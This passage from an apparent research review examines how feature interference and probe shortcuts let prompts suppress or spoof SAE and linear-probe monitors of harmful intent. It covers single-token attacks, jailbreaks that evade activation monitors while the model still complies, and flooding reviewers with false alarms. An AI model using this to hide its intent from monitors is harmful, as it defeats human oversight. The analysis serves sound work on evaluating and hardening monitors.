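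This contradicts the simple claim that robust networks always have less superposition. It may still be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result, because their models had the much harder task of distinguishing 1,000 classes. More features also needn't mean more harmful interference, because a network could arrange them so that the overlaps do less damage. Bereska and colleagues measured the number of features but not how they overlapped.

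### Non-robust features as a rival explanation

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to the data. Photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict what a photograph shows, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them. Some of these patterns are so faint that a small change to the pixels can reverse them, and the paper calls these non-robust features. In this account, an attack works because it replaces the faint patterns of one class with those of another.

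They tested this with training images whose labels look wrong to a person. For instance, they altered a photograph of a dog slightly so that a trained network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the altered images, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10% of the time, the new network got 63% right when they had chosen the false labels at random. It got 44% right when they always turned a given class into the same wrong class, which made the visible content of the training images misleading. The altered pixels must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

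The result also suggests that attacks transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the types that had learned most from these images.

Stevinson and colleagues reply that whether a feature is robust depends on how the network represents it. The same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and brittle if it interferes with them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features, which would explain why the mislabelled images taught the new network something true. They don't test this interpretation.

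Neither the data nor interference easily explains every result. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, the data can't be the whole cause, because attacks failed completely on networks that didn't have to compress. But Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network from scratch, and it still learned from the altered pixels. If those pixels exploited only overlaps peculiar to the first network, the second should have learned nothing from them. Interference can therefore explain the result only if both networks developed similar overlaps. The transfer experiments show that this can happen in a toy network, but no one has shown that it happened in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment.

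Both causes may be at work. Ilyas and colleagues say their results don't rule out other sources of vulnerability, and they mention another researcher's adversarial examples that don't rely on non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* tries to combine the two accounts. Its author, Adam Elimadi, used the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, whereas ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels. With fewer features to store, the network needed less superposition. But the experiment's design almost guaranteed this outcome. The attacks had a size of roughly 1, which was 10%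 of the size of an average input, while the weak features never exceeded 0.2. An attack could easily swamp any of them, so keeping them had little benefit.

The difference between the two accounts matters for a monitor. If a model infers harmful intent partly from faint patterns in the text, a small change to the text could weaken the harmful-intent feature itself without any interference. The model would then also be less likely to act on the intent.

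### Unusual combinations in place of small changes

The attacks described so far make tiny changes to many inputs. An attack on a monitor through unusual combinations of topics would instead use ordinary features at full strength. Wilkinson and Anley, at the security company NCC Group, studied this case in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*.

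They trained a small network with two branches to recognise handwritten digits. One branch classified each digit directly from a layer of features, most of which responded to a single digit. The other compressed the same features into two dimensions, recovered them with an offset and ReLU, and then classified the digit. On ordinary digits, compression made little difference to accuracy, which was 94.3% with it and 95.8% without it.

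Nearly 40 features shared the two dimensions, and the features for 5 lay between those for 0 and 3. Wilkinson and Anley therefore hand-drew a shape combining a 3 and a 0. The uncompressed features correctly registered parts of both digits and no part of a 5. After compression and recovery, the features for 5 were active, and this branch classified the drawing as a 5, while the other branch classified it as a 3. In a monitor, this would be spoofing. The drawing used only pure black and white, so the effect didn't depend on precise pixel values.

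Two dimensions are an extreme case, so Wilkinson and Anley looked for signs that the overlaps stay large in bigger models. In toy networks with up to about 1,000 dimensions, each feature's largest overlap with another feature first fell, to an average of about 0.14, as dimensions were added. It rose again to about 0.21 between 256 and 512 dimensions, and they had no convincing explanation for the increase.

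Wilkinson and Anley also examined an SAE with about 65,000 latents for one of Google's Gemma 2 language models. On average, a latent's direction had a cosine of 0.49 with its closest neighbour and 0.25 with the 27th closest. They calculate that four strongly overlapping features could together produce as large a reading as the target feature. For random directions in a space of this size, the closest neighbour would have a cosine of only about 0.1. Many of the large overlaps are therefore probably between related concepts, as they would be if several features related to explosives raised the reading for "bomb". Wilkinson and Anley acknowledge that they haven't separated such links from accidental overlaps. They also looked only for overlaps that raise a reading, so their figures don't show whether overlaps can suppress one.

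A language model presents a further obstacle that a digit classifier doesn't. The features of different words start out in the activations of different tokens, so they can interfere only if attention brings them together in the same activation. Wilkinson and Anley don't know whether an input could make attention bring together an unusual combination of features.

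## What small prompt changes do to SAE and probe readings

An experimenter can change a language model's prompt but can't set the model's features directly. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) therefore changed one token of a prompt at a time and measured how much the SAE's latent activations changed (*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*).

### One changed token

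Li and colleagues tested five SAEs, with about 16,000 to 131,000 latents each, on Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. The texts were mostly 5 to 30 tokens long and came from four datasets: harmful and harmless requests, business and sports headlines, positive and negative remarks from film reviews, and sentences about art and science. For each SAE and dataset, they chose 200 pairs, each matching a text from one category with an unrelated text from the other.

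Li and colleagues followed each text with a short phrase prompting the model to say what the text was about, and used the SAE to encode the activation at the last token. Their attacks could replace one token of the text or add one at the end. They tried every position separately and averaged the results, so an attacker who picks the most damaging position would do better than these averages suggest.

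They measured the overlap of two codes, which is the share of their k most active latents that the codes have in common, where k is the number of latents active for the second text. They also measured whether a change switched a chosen latent on or off. Switching a latent off is a simple form of suppression, and switching one on is a simple form of spoofing.

Li and colleagues found that changing a single token reduced the overlap between a text's SAE code and the original code to roughly 20–30%. This is about as low as the overlap between the unrelated texts they had paired, which they chose to have an overlap below 30% (35% for the smaller Gemma model). When they chose the change to move the code toward the other text's, the overlap with that text nearly doubled. They could also switch over 60% of the individual latents they selected, and about 90% when the goal was to turn a latent off.

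Li and colleagues consistently failed at one task, switching on the latents with the lowest values for a text. They suspect that many of these are dead latents, which no input activates. When they instead chose latents that the other text in the pair activated, they often succeeded.

These latents were not chosen for their relevance to safety. A latent that responds to a harmful request about finance but not to a harmless question may represent finance rather than harm. Li and colleagues also switched off two latents with clear published labels, but one responded to verbs such as "hurled" and "fled" and the other to "was" and "has". The results are most worrying for a monitor that raises a flag based on a single latent. A monitor that combines 150 latents, like Mallagundla and Patel's, needn't fail when one of them switches off.

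SAE codes in later layers were easier to disrupt but harder to make resemble a particular other code. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to the language model rather than the SAE. Prompt changes found on one model also disrupted the codes of another, though less strongly.

### Ordinary rewording

To test changes that weren't adversarial, Li and colleagues had another language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The most active latents overlapped with those of the original text by 66% to 73% on average, depending on the SAE, so about 30% of them changed although the meaning hardly did.

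Yet the synonyms didn't switch any of the selected latents on or off. We can learn little from the switching-on result, because that test used the least active latents, and changes aimed at switching those on had failed too. The switching-off test used the most active latents, and changes aimed at switching those off usually worked. A strong latent can therefore look very stable under ordinary rewording and still be easy to switch off deliberately.

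Synonyms may lower the overlap mainly by affecting latents that were barely active. Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied how paraphrases affect TopK SAEs in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026). In GPT-2, a small older model, 94% of the active latents closest to the cutoff stopped being active when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. Raising k from 32 to 128 made the SAE's reconstructions more accurate but put more latents near the cutoff. The chance that a rarely active latent stayed active after a paraphrase then fell from about 65% to 50%.

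The Gemma SAEs instead have a learned cutoff for each latent, but small changes can push a borderline latent across that too. The overlap measure adds another cutoff because it counts only the k most active latents. This reshuffling would hardly affect a monitor that reads a strongly active latent, but one that looks for a faint sign of harmful intent would be more vulnerable to it.

A latent can be unreliable even when its label correctly describes the texts that activate it, because it may fail to activate on similar texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested 1,347 latents whose labels scored highly for accuracy on new texts similar to those that activate them. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

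### Linear probes on the same prompts

Li and colleagues also checked whether a linear probe gave the same readings on the altered texts. For each model and dataset, they trained a probe on the raw activations to detect one broad concept, such as whether a request is harmful. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then ran each probe on 600 altered texts. The table shows how many percentage points higher the rate of missed detections was on the altered texts than on the originals.

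| Concept | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Business news | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Art or humanities | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For harmful requests, the largest increase was about 14 more misses in 600 texts, so a weighted sum of the activations could still detect the broad concept. The models' summaries of the altered texts also rarely mentioned the changed token.

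Li and colleagues chose the prompt changes to disrupt the SAE's code, without selecting for changes that lower a probe's score, so their results don't show that linear probes are more robust than SAEs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts blocked none of 300 prompts altered by an adaptive attack.

The two monitors were also used for different tasks. The probe combined thousands of numbers into one decision about a broad concept, while the SAE tests counted changes in individual latents. A classifier trained on the SAE's whole code might also have kept detecting harmful requests, but Li and colleagues didn't test one on the altered texts. A fair comparison would require training both monitors on the same examples, setting their thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate, and putting equal effort into misleading each.

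### SAE codes or raw activations for detecting harm

Other researchers have compared the two kinds of monitor on the same task, though without an adversary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The researchers trained classifiers on up to 128 SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B and compared them with five standard methods that use the model's raw activations. They expected SAEs to help most when the training data were poor, so they also tried very few examples, unequal class sizes, and wrong labels.

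SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. With normal training data and classifiers that read only the last token, they beat the standard methods on about 2% of the tasks. When the SAE classifier could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, it won on about 20% of the 60 tasks tested this way, but this fell to about 9% once the standard methods could also use the whole text. An SAE monitor can therefore look better than it is if its builders compare it with a weak probe.

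SAE classifiers also tended to do worse than linear probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) After Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The latent represented something narrower than the concept, which is a different problem from interference.

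Smith and colleagues tested harmful-intent detection on prompts that included unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did noticeably worse on the new prompts.

Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation to find out whether the SAE had lost relevant information. On familiar kinds of prompt, this probe's AUC was about 0.002 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar kinds it was 0.04 to 0.05 lower. The information the SAE discarded was therefore mostly useful for unfamiliar prompts, and ordinary test data would not have revealed this.

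SAEs may still decompose activations well despite these results. In a discussion of the work by Smith and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not make a better classifier, because a small set of understandable concepts needn't generalise better than a dense probe. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE hadn't found the right concepts. Marks's objection is reasonable about what SAEs represent, but a developer choosing a monitor mostly needs to know which one detects more.

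More recent evidence is mixed. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time and testing on it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier using raw activations had an AUC of 0.912, and the one using SAE codes had 0.838. With the larger Gemma 3 27B, the SAE classifier did better, with 76.2% accuracy compared with 68.3% for the raw one.

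Even on Llama, where the SAE classifier was less accurate overall, it beat the raw-activation classifier on 9 of the 17 test sets (Fomin merged two of the datasets). Nearly three quarters of the overall gap came from one large set of malicious instructions hidden in other text, where the SAE classifier got 26% right and the raw-activation classifier got 63%. The choice of model and test data can thus matter more than the choice between SAE codes and raw activations.

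Fomin also found that both kinds of classifier partly learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. Testing on held-out prompts from the same datasets had given the raw Llama classifier an AUC of 0.997. Classifiers can rely on different accidental patterns, which fail on different datasets, and this may help explain why it is hard to say which kind is better overall. Fomin stresses that leaving a dataset out of training doesn't test resistance to an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

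### Whether interference caused the changes

Li and colleagues didn't test why the SAE codes changed. Interference is a plausible cause, since Wilkinson and Anley measured strong overlap between the closest features in a Gemma 2 SAE, but there are several other plausible causes.

The altered text may have had different features. Li and colleagues assume that changing one token changes the meaning only slightly, but in a headline of five to ten tokens, one new word can change the subject. Different SAE latents would then correctly reflect the new text. The probe results don't rule this out, because a request can stay harmful while its topic changes.

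The amortisation gap could also contribute, as could displacement by stronger latents in the Llama SAE, which uses TopK. Displacement can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues saw similar results in the Gemma SAEs, where each latent has its own cutoff. Another reason for caution is that Bolik and colleagues lost latents by adding adjectives, and interference alone seemed unlikely to explain those losses.

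To find the cause, one would have to split the change in a latent's value into contributions from known features. Let eᵢ be the encoder weights for latent i, as before, and let Δ stand for the altered text's value minus the original's. The value before the cutoff then changes by

Δaᵢ(eᵢ·vᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Δaⱼ(eᵢ·vⱼ) + eᵢ·Δξ

where ξ is the residual, as before. The first term is a real change in how strongly the model represents the concept. The sum over other features is the change in interference, and the last term remains unexplained. For a linear probe, w replaces eᵢ.

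Suppose a latent has a cutoff of 0.5 and switches off when its value falls from 1.2 to 0.2. If the concept itself accounts for −0.1 of the change, other features for −0.8 and the unexplained part for −0.1, interference alone was enough to switch the latent off, since it would have lowered the value to 0.4. If the concept instead accounts for −0.8 and other features for −0.1, the latent switched off because the model represented the concept more weakly. Li and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these cases. In a TopK SAE, one would also have to track the cutoff, which depends on the other latents.

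The difficult part is measuring the strengths and directions without relying on the SAE under test. If they came from that SAE, its errors would look like real changes in the features. Researchers could instead write pairs of texts that differ in one labelled property, such as language, topic or harmful intent, and use the average difference in activations as that property's direction. If there are fewer of these directions than activation dimensions, and none is a linear combination of the others, a least-squares fit to an activation gives all the strengths at once. Fitting them together corrects for overlaps among the listed features but not for overlaps with unlisted ones, so a large unexplained term would leave the question open.

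An experiment could then check this split by adding only the estimated changes in the other features to the original activation and running the encoder again. If the latent switches off even though the concept's own contribution is unchanged, interference alone is enough to switch it off. Repeating the test on the synonym versions would show whether the targeted changes cause more interference than ordinary rewording does.

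The closest existing work is by Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained linear classifiers on SAE codes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then kept the classifiers fixed while varying the prompts. The variations included small edits, irrelevant sentences and different formatting. None was designed to fool the classifier, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of its decisions changed. (This counts changes in either direction, so it isn't comparable to the rise in missed detections that Li and colleagues measured for probes.)

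Because the score is a weighted sum of latents, Mei and Ma could calculate exactly how much each latent contributed to a change in it. For each prompt, they identified the latents that repeatedly moved in the same direction when they varied the wording, typically about 20. On new variations, these latents accounted for around 60% of the variance in the score changes, although the full classifiers used 415 and 862 latents. Restoring only these latents to their original values in the classifier corrected about 72% of its errors. These latents also contributed about twice as much to the score changes as the latents with the largest weights, so a developer who checked only the heavily weighted latents would miss much of the problem.

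In all 27 SAEs that Mei and Ma examined, changes to the surrounding context or format moved the latents more than small edits to punctuation or wording did. Interference between new features in the context and existing ones could explain this, but so could the model representing a request differently in a new context. Their calculation can't separate the two explanations because it starts from the latents' values after encoding. If a paragraph about tax lowered the harmful-intent latent through an overlap, the calculation would show a change in that latent, just as it would if the model had represented the intent more weakly. Splitting each latent's own change at the encoder, before the cutoff, would distinguish these cases.

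## Whether a prompt can hide intent from a monitor while the model still acts on it

Lowering a monitor's reading helps an attacker only if the model still carries out the harmful request. The prompt therefore has to activate features whose interference keeps the harmful-intent reading low everywhere the monitor measures activations, while leaving the request clear enough for the model to follow.

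### Finding text that produces the combination

Researchers can add any vector to an activation, a technique called steering, but a user has to choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 8B has about 128,000 tokens, which gives roughly 10¹⁰² possible prompts of 20 tokens. That is far fewer than the 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features out of a million. Prompts must be at least 87 tokens long for there to be as many prompts as feature combinations, and nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish.

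Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt exactly. Prompts produce only a countable set of activations, and a steered activation would have to land on one of them to match a prompt. Even if someone chooses the steering vector so that one token's activation matches another prompt's, the match almost surely breaks at the next token. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matches in three small models. When they replaced each steered activation with the nearest one that a token could produce, they usually recovered the original prompt.

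But a monitor can fail without an exact match, because a huge region of activation space scores below its threshold. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out text that suppresses the monitor's score, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close the activations from ordinary prompts can come to steered ones. The theorem does mean that adding interference directly to an activation can't prove that a prompt would have the same effect. In one of their tests, a model trained to resist manipulation of its activations never complied with harmful requests under a simple text attack, but complied with 91% of the same requests when steered.

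Features also activate in groups. A paragraph that activates "tax" will probably activate "money", "dates" and "government" too. If overlaps are random, these extra features have little effect on the score. In the earlier estimate, the 15 most negatively overlapping features out of a million lowered the score by about 1.05. If nine other features activated alongside each of those, the extra 135 would typically shift the total by √(135/4096), or about 0.18, in either direction.

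Getting 15 unrelated features to full strength in one token's activation is probably harder. Earlier layers compute the strengths non-linearly, so passages about sailing and tax may have different effects together than separately. The overlaps between features may also not be random. If language models resemble the toy network trained on Wikipedia words, the vocabulary that usually accompanies harmful intent raises the monitor's reading of that intent, so the wording of the request would counteract attempts to suppress the reading.

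### Keeping the reading low at every token and layer

The best probe that Kramár and colleagues built by hand averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Interference has to keep every window below the threshold to suppress it. If 20 windows each had an independent 90% chance of staying below the threshold, all 20 would stay below it about 12% of the time. Real windows overlap and share context, so their errors would tend to occur together and the chance would be higher.

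Cunningham and colleagues describe probes that can combine activations from several layers. The score is still one weighted sum, but to hide intent from such a probe, interference at one layer has to outweigh the signal from all the layers.

Interference that disrupts one probe may also leave another intact. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted probes to detect harmful prompts in four small chat models. One probe used the largest value of each activation entry across the prompt, and another used only the activation at the last token before the reply. At the same layer, the two probe vectors were about 73 degrees apart. Removing the last-token direction from the activations changed the AUC of a probe refitted to the largest values by at most 0.02.

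A monitor that reads the reply gets another chance to detect harm. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) examined successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Some prompts produced little or no harm signal, but the signal returned while the model was writing its harmful reply. It was weaker for one kind of jailbreak than for the others. The study didn't test whether interference had hidden the signal in the prompt. The returning signal may also reflect the reply's harmful content rather than the original intent.

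### Preserving the request

Disguising a request can make the model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, but only 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Neither disguise was meant to cause interference, so we can't infer from these figures how much unrelated topics would reduce accuracy. The large difference between the two suggests that an attacker could look for a disguise that reduces it less.

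Added text can also change what the user is asking for. If it makes a request to break into a server look like a request to protect one, the harmful-intent feature weakens and the monitor's lower score is partly correct. The model may then give advice on protecting the server, which is no use to the attacker.

In published experiments, including those in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), activation monitors have missed harmful content while the model still behaved harmfully. This doesn't show that superposition is the cause, because a monitor can fail in the same way if it learned an unreliable pattern from its training examples.

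### What the attacker knows

Someone with the model's weights can compute its activations for any text and, if they also have the probe, the probe's score. A user of a closed service sees only the replies and perhaps whether the service blocked a conversation. The user can learn a little about the monitor from each block, but not which features caused it.

Keeping a probe secret may give limited protection if the model's weights are public, because people who train probes on similar examples can end up with similar vectors. Two of Llorente-Saguer's fitting methods gave vectors only 9 degrees apart on average when they read the activations in the same way. But access to a related model isn't always enough. A probe fitted to the base version of Gemma 3 1B caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat version at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75% for a probe fitted to the chat version.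 In toy networks, attacks transferred reliably only when the feature directions were arranged similarly.

Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements to Gemini's probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Keeping the probe secret is therefore probably not enough if an attacker can try many times and learn from the results.

### Whether the monitor and the model read the same direction

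The strongest objection to this kind of attack is that hiding intent from the monitor may also hide it from the model. If a later layer reads harmful intent along the probe vector w, interference lowers the layer's reading and the monitor's reading equally, so the model can't act on the intent.

However, a model can carry out a harmful request without recognising it as harmful. To explain how to break into a server, it has to represent the server and the break-in, but it uses the judgement that this is harmful mainly to decide whether to refuse. Chua and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, nearly at right angles in late layers, and some jailbreaks succeeded even though the prompt registered as harmless. Hiding harmfulness from both the monitor and the model could therefore make compliance more likely. The objection is stronger for a monitor that detects the subject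 of the request, such as breaking into servers, because the model can't give a useful answer without representing that subject.

Experiments on other concepts show that the monitor and the model sometimes share a direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports one direction in Gemma 2 2B that both detected a formatting habit and removed it when added to the activation. For questions about invented places and events, a probe detected the invention perfectly, but its direction was about 83 degrees from the one that made the model decline to answer. The angle alone is weak evidence, because many different directions could detect the invented names, and the angle didn't predict which behaviours the researchers could control.

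Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They compared the SAE latents that most affected a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B with those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Only 12 of the top 100 were the same. Removing 16 shared latents changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, but moved the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones did. The difference in changed answers was smaller (12% compared with 8.5%) on statements they hadn't used for the ranking. A probe's reading can therefore change a lot while most answers stay the same, at least when researchers edit the activations directly.

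In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), models represented what a user wanted more reliably than they acted on it. Adding a direction for that intent to the activations at the layer where a probe detected it best didn't change the models' behaviour, but adding a differently fitted direction at a later layer did.

#### Several directions for intent

Suppose a later layer reads intent with a vector u, at an angle θ to the monitor's vector w, and that both vectors have length 1 and pick up the intent equally strongly. Suppose also that an attacker chooses features only to lower the monitor's score. Each feature direction has a part along w and a remainder. If the remainders have no systematic relation to u, their effects on the model's reading mostly cancel, so the interference in that reading is about cos θ times the interference in the monitor's. When the monitor's reading reaches zero, the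 model therefore keeps about 1 − cos θ of its original reading, which is 71% at 73 degrees but only 6% at 20 degrees.

Nobody has measured the angle between a probe for harmful intent and the vector that the model uses. Llorente-Saguer's 73 degrees is the angle between two probes. Within one way of reading the activations, his results support the objection, because most of the harm signal was in a single direction. After he removed that direction and fitted a new probe, the average AUC fell to 0.60 for the largest-value version and 0.78 for the last-token version.

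By contrast, *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) removed the first probe's direction for each of 55 kinds of harm and found that new probes were still accurate. But it used only ten harmful prompts per category, so the new probes may have picked up accidental differences. Refusal seems to involve several directions that work independently, according to *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). For harmful intent, there is better evidence that the direction depends on which tokens' activations the probe reads than that a single activation encodes intent in many redundant directions.

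#### Non-linear recovery by later layers

A later layer might also recover intent that a linear probe can't read, since non-linear methods can read many more features from the same number of dimensions. A single neuron can't do much better than a probe, but a combination of neurons can. In the earlier example, where tax had strength 2 and an overlap of −0.4 with harmful intent, the reading for harmful intent was only 0.2. If one neuron detects tax with a reading of 1.6, and the layer uses this to add back 0.4 × 1.6, the reading for harmful intent rises to 0.84. Unlike a tilted probe, a layer with many neurons can make a different correction for each topic.

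Vompa argues that language models can use features that SAEs and linear probes can't read. The argument relies on *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024), which constructs a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) whose layers carry out the steps of a sparse-recovery method. But that network solves problems whose measurements are supplied in its prompt, so the result doesn't show that language models learn to untangle their own features.

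If a layer recovers the intent and writes it back into the activation, a probe at a later layer can read it. Non-linear recovery therefore helps an attacker mainly against monitors that read earlier layers.

A model's activations probably retain the information needed to recover a prompt's hidden intent. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. So a harmful prompt almost never has exactly the same activation as a harmless one. But the difference may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show that a later layer can extract the intent from it.

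### Why spoofing is easier

The geometry makes spoofing an absent feature only slightly easier than suppressing a present one. Vompa notes that all k active features can interfere with the reading of an absent feature, while only the other k − 1 can interfere with the reading of a present one. Li and colleagues even found it easier to switch chosen SAE latents off than on.

Spoofing is easier than suppression because the model doesn't have to do anything harmful. The text can be muddled or useless as long as it raises the monitor's score. If the monitor uses the highest score from any window in the prompt, spoofing only has to push one window above the threshold, while suppression has to keep every window below it. Spoofing may not even need interference. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cyber requests closely resemble common requests from people defending their systems, so an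 ordinary security question may already score near the threshold.

False alarms burden reviewers, who have to read harmless conversations, and legitimate users, whose requests the service blocks. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A probe that catches 80% of harmful conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate, about the average for Llorente-Saguer's best method, would catch 80 and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 1,250 would be correct.

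Production systems do much better. The full system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. On the same service, those rates would produce 5,000 and 38,000 flags a day. Even if the 5,000 flags included all 100 harmful conversations, 98% would still be false alarms. Reviewing all 5,000 at five minutes each would take about 417 hours a day.

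Someone who could get another 5,000 harmless conversations flagged would double that work while adding only 0.05% to the traffic. A monitor that only passes flagged conversations to a second classifier would limit the damage, because the spoofed text would have to fool both. Without a second check, the developer might raise the flagging threshold, which would make harmful requests easier to hide.

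## Missed detections and false alarms with other causes

A monitor may miss a harmful request full of unrelated material for reasons other than interference. It may have learned the wrong thing from its training examples, or the request may be unlike any of them.

Suppose a developer trains a linear probe on harmful requests that use words such as "bomb" and "malware" and on harmless requests about cooking and travel. The model represents harmful intent and dangerous vocabulary as different features, but the two always occur together in these examples, so training can't separate them. The probe vector might have an overlap of 0.4 with the intent feature and 0.6 with the vocabulary feature. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches every harmful training example, because each scores 1. But it misses a harmful request that avoids dangerous vocabulary, which scores 0.4, and flags a history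 lesson about bombs, which scores 0.6.

This 0.6 comes from a feature other than the monitored one, so it looks the same as interference in the formula for the score. However, the training data caused this overlap, and new examples in which intent and vocabulary vary independently could remove it. Superposition causes overlaps even when the training examples are ideal.

A missed detection or false alarm can have at least three causes. The probe may have learned a shortcut, which is a feature that accompanies harmful intent in the training data but isn't part of that intent. The input may differ from the training data, for instance in language or format, so that the probe's weights or threshold no longer suit it. Or other active features may have interfered with a probe that otherwise detects harmful intent well. *Probing the Probes* (2025) tested probes for many concepts and found that shortcuts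 are common even in accurate ones.

### Instruction patterns and trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for shortcuts in probes for harmful requests. They withdrew one version in November 2025 because of errors in the experimental procedure and posted a revision the next month. The version they published in July 2026 has the same conclusions. The figures here come from the preprint.

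In one experiment, probes were trained on three models to separate a set of harmful prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday harmless instructions. The probes were 99.5–99.6% accurate on new prompts from the same two sources. Accuracy fell to 34–43% on AdvBench, a different collection that contains only harmful requests, so every error there was a missed detection.

This is worse than guessing, so the probes must have treated some property of AdvBench as a sign of harmlessness. That property may have been the form of the text, because both AdvBench and Alpaca consist of direct instructions. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely processed the text, were already 94–98% accurate on the familiar sources, so telling those sources apart evidently takes little understanding of harm.

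Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with similar-sounding harmless ones, such as "book" for "bomb", while keeping the grammar and sentence structure. The cleaned prompts are harmless, so a probe that detects harm should not flag them. On Gemma 3 4B, accuracy fell from 99% to about 23–30%, so the probes flagged at least 70% of the harmless prompts. After further rewording to change the instruction patterns, accuracy rose to 82.7% for a linear classifier and 90.2% for a small neural network. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words. Simple methods that count short word sequences did about as well as the probes on the original data.

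The cleaned prompts are an imperfect test because some of the replacements are odd. One example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which a model could well interpret as a misspelling of the original. Some false alarms may therefore come from unfamiliar text or from the model inferring the missing word.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along the directions in which they vary most, and the cleaned prompts landed near the harmful ones. But the activations may still contain information about harm. Llorente-Saguer found that the harm direction is about 82 degrees from the direction in which activations for harmless prompts vary most, so this kind of plot could easily miss it.

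Shortcuts also affect probes for other behaviours. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that deception probes can flag honest replies because of accidental correlations. How well the probes worked depended mainly on the pair of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples.

### A reversed ranking

A probe that relies on particular words should fail when those words are removed. *The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) tested this on several language models. Removing the most predictive words lowered the probes' AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10.

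An AUC below 0.5, the level of guessing, means a probe tends to rank texts backwards. At 0.10, a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one in only a tenth of comparisons. Reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUC to 0.90, so the probe still detects a difference in the altered texts but scores it in the wrong direction.

Losing a shortcut doesn't fully explain this. If the deleted words had been the probe's only evidence, the AUC should have fallen only to about 0.5. Something in the remaining text must have pushed the scores of harmful prompts below those of harmless ones. Deleting words leaves broken sentences, which may resemble the harmless training examples more than the harmful ones. Deletion can also make a prompt harmless. "How do I build a bomb" without its last word is no longer a dangerous question, and a sound probe should give it a low score. The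 result is strong evidence that the probes depended on those words, but weaker evidence that they ignored intent.

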